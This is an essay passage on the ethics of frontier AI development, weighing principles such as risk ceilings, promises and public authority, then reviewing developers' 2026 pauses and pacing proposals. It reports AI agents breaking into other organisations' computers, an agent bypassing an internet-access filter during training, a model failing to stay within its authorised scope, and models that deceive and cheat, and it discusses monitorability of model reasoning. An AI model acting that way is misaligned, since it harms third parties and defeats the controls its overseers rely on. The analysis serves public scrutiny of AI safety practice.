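- Outside evaluators put the chance that a developer's next system will cause a catastrophe at 2%, above its ceiling of 1%. A rival's system carries a 6% risk. Only the first system finished matters, and if the developer competes, each company is equally likely to finish first.
- A developer's model finds a flaw that attackers could use to shut down hospitals within days. Two other developers know about the flaw and think a warning to the software's maintainer is too likely to leak.
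- A developer has promised to publish the full results of its hacking tests. The results now include working attacks on software that nobody has repaired.
- A government demands a hacking model without the developer's published ban on attacking civilian power grids.

| Conflict | Lowest total risk first | Ceiling on imposed risk first | Public authority first | Published promises first | Where they agree |
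|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling against a worse rival | Train, unless this makes the rival much more careless | Don't train | Don't train without public approval | Don't train if the ceiling was a promise | No agreement |
| Deference to peers against an urgent danger | Warn, if this still looks safer after allowing for the peers' doubts | Warn, if the risk from a leak stays below the ceiling | Ask the national cyber agency, and warn if it can't answer in time | Warn, unless the developer promised secrecy | All allow a private warning if a leak is unlikely and no promise or official order forbids it |
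| Promise against changed circumstances | Leave out the attacks | Leave out the attacks if they would break the ceiling | Give the regulator everything and let it decide what to publish | Publish all that is safe and explain the omission | All can accept leaving out the attacks |
| Government demand against the company's limits | Supply the model only if refusing would lead to more harm | Refuse if the attacks would break the ceiling, even against a legal order | Refuse a request if it wishes, but obey a valid legal order | Refuse, unless a valid order overrides the promise | All allow a challenge in court |

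The conflict over the worse rival is the hardest. If the developer stays out, the total risk is 6%. If it competes, the risk is 4%, the average of its own system's 2% and the rival's 6%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, those two percentage points amount to 160 million expected deaths, a very large number to accept for the sake of keeping to a risk ceiling. But the gain depends on fragile estimates. It vanishes if the developer's own system carries a 6% risk, or if competition makes the rival hurry and raises its risk to 10%. The developer is also badly placed to judge either number fairly.

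Deference to peers gives way more easily when the danger is urgent. The peers' doubts are evidence that the warning might leak, so the developer should limit who learns of the flaw. But it should still warn the maintainer, because the hospitals have only days and the maintainer remains free to decide what to do with the information.

Breaking the promise to publish is less serious than it looks. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a critic of Ross, described a similar case in which someone promises to replace a violin string by four o'clock, but the violinist falls ill and can never play again. Ross answered that common sense should guide how people interpret a promise, and that both parties would have understood this one to lapse. Pickard-Cambridge thought it lapsed simply because keeping it would do no good. On either account, a promise to publish test results doesn't plausibly require the developer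 to publish instructions for attacking a hospital. A rival's faster progress doesn't excuse the developer in the same way, since the developer could have foreseen it when making the promise.

The orderings differ most over the demand for the hacking model if it becomes a valid legal order. A developer that puts public authority first must then obey once its appeals fail, while one that puts the ceiling first must still refuse and accept the penalty. Until there is such an order, the developer can decline to sell, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Department of Defense.

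### Whether restraint needs less justification

If a developer isn't sure which principle should take priority, holding back may seem safest. Many people think, with good reason, that restraint needs less justification than intervention. A company can release a withheld model later, but it can't recall a published attack or restore a rival's lost work. Restraint also involves no force and leaves other companies free to make their own decisions.

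Many deontologists have a further reason, because they think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Critics such as Shelly Kagan reject that distinction and argue that someone who could easily prevent a death but doesn't is as much to blame as someone who causes one.

Withholding help can do harm, and one can accept this without going as far as Kagan. If only one developer can find the flaws in a hospital's software before criminals do, the hospital may suffer because that developer didn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of threshold deontology that applies to permissions as well as prohibitions. Under it, people may put their own projects first until the consequences of doing so become awful. A developer's freedom to withhold help would have the same kind of limit.

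A lost lead may also be impossible to recover, even if the company can restart training whenever it likes. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei thinks American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six months to a year. A six-week delay that held up all of a company's progress would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

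How much of its lead a developer loses by delaying depends on what it stops. Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If he is right, such a delay gives up little of the lead but also gives safety researchers very little time. A developer can't both claim credit for a long delay and complain about losing its lead unless the pause really slows its progress.

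The distinction can also be abused. The legal scholar Leo Katz uses the word "avoision" for the legalistic evasion of moral rules that depend on how people describe their acts. For example, a developer that wanted to cripple a smaller competitor could stop selling it a model that the competitor's products depend on. Declining to supply the model would sound like restraint, but the developer's purpose would be to obstruct.

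Developers should favour restraint by default only when it has the features that make it seem safer. A private warning to a software maintainer is an intervention, but it needs less justification than withdrawing a model from a hospital overnight, which is a form of restraint. The warning uses no force and leaves the maintainer free to decide how to respond, while patients could die before anyone reverses the withdrawal.

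### The verdict on the test case

The developer in the test case should not release its hacking model to everyone now. Doing so would endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk, and neither the expected arrival of rival models nor the developer's confidence justifies that.

The developer might reply that a release would only bring forward attacks that will happen anyway. Some deontologists think hastening a harm is less serious than causing one. For example, they would let a rescuer cut the rope if a falling climber is about to drag him down. But the climber was certain to die within moments, whereas a hospital can use the six months to repair its software.

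Breaking into the rivals' computers is also wrong. Even a threshold deontologist who would allow a break-in to prevent a catastrophe could not justify one here, because the developer has time to take its evidence to a government. The developer may lobby openly for export controls and for rules that would bind it as well as its rivals.

The developer should start helping defenders at once. Some of the principles require this and the others at least permit it, so no principle has to give way. Heath's account of business ethics allows the developer to withhold the model from defenders too, but that would waste the months in which only this developer can help them. The developer should report the most dangerous flaws first, help pay for repairs, and let an outside body hear appeals from organisations it turns down.

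A staged release can follow if the developer checks its customers, widens access only as repairs progress, and gives someone outside the company the power to stop the next stage. It must also complete any outside testing it has promised before it opens general access.

The principles conflict over how long to pause the successor. The developer should pause it now, which every principle permits and several require. But suppose that after five months the rivals are still racing, no new law exists, and evaluators estimate the risks at 2% for the successor and 6% for a rival's system. A developer that put the total risk first would resume unless resuming made its rivals much more careless. One with a 1% ceiling on risk would stay paused. One that put public authority first would wait for approval, and one that put promises first would do whatever it had announced.

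The developer's freedom to decide should give way. When the pause begins, the developer should sign a contract that allows an independent body, chosen by someone else, to refuse the training run. That body, rather than the company that stands to gain, would compare the total risks. It should hear the argument about careless rivals and may conclude that the argument justifies exceeding the ceiling. If the developer has promised a minimum length for the pause, it must keep that promise as well. A contract doesn't give this body democratic authority, so a public regulator should take over the decision when one exists.

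If the body refuses, the developer should stay paused even though its rivals continue. This could be a serious mistake, because if the estimates are right, the total risk will be 6% instead of 4%. But if the developer overrides a refusal whenever it believes it is the most careful, its rivals could do the same, and each of them may also believe it is the most careful.

The contract also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the body doesn't answer by then. Silence should count as a refusal to let the developer train the successor, because training could lead to irreversible harm. It should count as permission to send private reports to software maintainers, because hospitals remain exposed while the developer waits.

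## What developers decided in 2026

From July 2026, frontier developers had to settle real conflicts of this kind themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers, although no law required it and no rival had agreed to do the same. Both companies also continued to release stronger models.

### The pauses of August and September

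OpenAI first paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days after that date, it began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to customers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that a security sprint after the break-in had also halted a quarter of the company's production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Engineers from those projects worked on securing OpenAI's systems instead.

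The controls failed again within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

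OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. A fault in the model is a stronger reason to withhold it than a general worry about pace, because every customer would be exposed to the fault.

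On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it found by reviewing 141,000 test runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

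Other developers had similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. In September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

### The call to pace the frontier

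On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him although it had done little damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

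Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can now learn more from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late, once researchers have the real system to study.

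He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting the evaluators. Their presence could make later promises to slow down easier to check, but it does not itself slow development. The limits on pace depended on other companies and governments.

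Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as Republic World reports. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also backed the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. He was right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow down alone, but his advice doesn't help a company that fears being the only one to slow down.

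The companies that supported the call kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, along with Mythos 5.2, which it restricted to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told CNBC.

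Penn's answer is consistent with the essay, in which Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. But in an assurance game, a developer holds back only if it can see that its rivals are holding back too. If a developer can pace itself and still release a new flagship model every few weeks, its rivals can't tell from the releases whether it has slowed down.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

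Amodei announced more definite measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".
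- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.
- It adopted the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and exempted safety work.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 others. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up isolated computing clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal. Its Responsible Scaling Officer must now approve a risk assessment before each more powerful training run.

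The cost is uncertain. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as Eadicicco reports, but gave no sum. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic loses sales by holding back general release, but its staff can still use the models. After 14 days, they may also use a new model to build its successor. The release pause therefore protects the public from misuse by customers but does little to slow the process that Amodei considers most dangerous.

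Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day and closed at $106.45, according to the Associated Press. The rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, and the many funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the training delay. The delay had also been public since 26 October, when it appeared in the prospectus. Even after the rise, the shares were below the $111.50 at which they began trading on 19 November.

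### OpenAI's limits without a number

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. They propose limits on superintelligence and say these limits could rise over time. They justify them by arguing that people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. OpenAI also wants proof that safeguards are sufficient before a developer passes each new capability threshold.

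The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Researchers can currently read much of the reasoning a model writes out while solving a problem, but Brockman warned that this may work less well as models do more computation without writing it down. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for shared measures of AI progress.

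OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity. If a model predicts each word of an *n*-word text from the words before it, and gives the correct words probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

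Companies could compare their perplexity figures only if they tested their models on the same text, divided it into the same units and made sure that no model had seen it in training. A limit on perplexity alone would also be easy to get round, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI says that other evaluations should accompany the measure. It has begun to publish its own figures, which gives outsiders something to compare if rivals do the same.

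The statement contains no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI didn't announce a new pause with the statement, but referred to the September pause and complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

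Each company also said when it would stop. Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future to do so. Neither company says what evidence would meet its condition or who would decide. Executives who have staked their careers on building AI safely may be slow to conclude that they can't. They would find it much harder to explain away a stated trigger, such as a failed test of whether researchers can detect deception.

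### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that their abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI.

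Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers such reports very hard to interpret, and a gain of that size for individuals clearly doesn't make the company 12 times as productive. METR found that AI still can't contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could soon change. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

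A six-week delay is small compared with a near doubling of pace. If Anthropic worked at 1.9 times its old rate but stopped all progress for six weeks in a year, it would still make about 87 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate in the other 46 weeks, or 1.7 times as much as it used to make in a full year. The actual delay stops only a small part of Anthropic's progress. Three unreleased models contributed to the speed-up, and Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and the third in September or October, according to The Indian Express. Amodei had given this acceleration as his first reason for alarm, so METR's finding supports his diagnosis. It also suggests that his September essay had not slowed his own company by the end of October.

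Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern about a roadmap is a good reason if the details would really help rivals, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

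METR could compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. The public risk report from August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

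The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic told investors that no current model had. METR's figures don't settle the matter. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its share alone would raise the pace to about 1.7. But the comparison leaves out the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

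### Objections to the November plan

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally, is increasingly critical of the company. Critics of regulation also dislike the plan, and the two groups share some complaints.

No outsider saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see training begin. One critic on X accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. That is less likely because Anthropic disclosed its decision to delay in its prospectus in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did delay something. But the prospectus gave protecting weights from theft as the only reason, and the essay a month later added alignment. METR's researchers inside Anthropic could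 settle the dates by publishing when training began and what the earlier plan had been.

The 14-day rule is harder to check, because someone has to decide which research counts as safety work. A study of how models deceive people, for example, might also help Anthropic train more capable models. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches replies that Amodei names nobody who checks the 14 days or keeps a log of which projects used the new model. Keeping such a log would take Anthropic very little effort.

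The company also decides when it is ready. Tech Trenches compares the delay with Anthropic's June offer to pause if its rivals did, and says the new version "drops the rivals and keeps the exit". This is partly a compliment, because a delay that doesn't depend on rivals actually happens. But the objection that Anthropic can end the delay when it chooses is still sound, and Amodei gave the best argument for it when he wrote that nobody should rely on big tech companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution". He was arguing for a law, but his point also applies to Anthropic's delay until Congress passes one.

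Others object that the delay is too short to achieve much without an international agreement. Lifland wants a slowdown of years and talks with China. Amodei estimated in September that researchers need an extra year or two, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. His proposed law would bind only American companies, while Chinese companies released new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills intended to slow China. If he is right about the lead, it is long enough for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days but not for a slowdown of years, which would still need China's agreement.

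The plan may also favour the companies already at the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that firms with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could block it. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt. A challenger about to reach the frontier would still be covered, but Congress could lower its costs by paying for the tests. Le Pogam's worry about officials is reasonable after the Department of Defense's treatment of Anthropic, and a right of appeal would partly address it.

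### The principles behind the decisions

The companies didn't say which principle they put first, but their actions give some evidence. This table lists each decision with the ranking of principles it fits best.

| Decision | What rivals did | What outsiders could check | Ordering it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses | Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents | The break-in, through outside investigations, but not the pauses | Ceiling on imposed risk |
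| OpenAI's September pause and shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Google and Anthropic released new models within weeks | That GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear, but not the test results | Ceiling on imposed risk |
| Anthropic's August halt to evaluations and environments | OpenAI had already paused some training | Similar misbehaviour in British government tests | Ceiling on imposed risk |
| Amodei's September proposal | OpenAI matched the promise of evaluators, on narrower terms | The terms of access that each company published | Lowest total risk |
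| Anthropic's November measures | No matching delay was known by early December | Whether new models reach the public, but not the original training date | Ceiling in practice, lowest total risk in the argument for it |
| OpenAI's November statement | No other company had adopted its limits by early December | OpenAI's published perplexity figures | Ceiling, with shared standards |

The pauses only loosely match the idea of a risk ceiling, because none of the companies published a level of risk that it would not exceed. They stopped when something had gone wrong or when their safeguards seemed too weak, without waiting for rivals. That counts against the claim that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. But most of the pauses with a known length lasted weeks, and a company several months ahead can pause that long without losing its lead. None of the pauses shows what a developer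 would do if holding back meant losing the lead for good.

No company put public authority first. Amodei asked for a law that would let regulators block dangerous models, and OpenAI wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Meanwhile, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on its own judgement, and Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether to begin pretraining.
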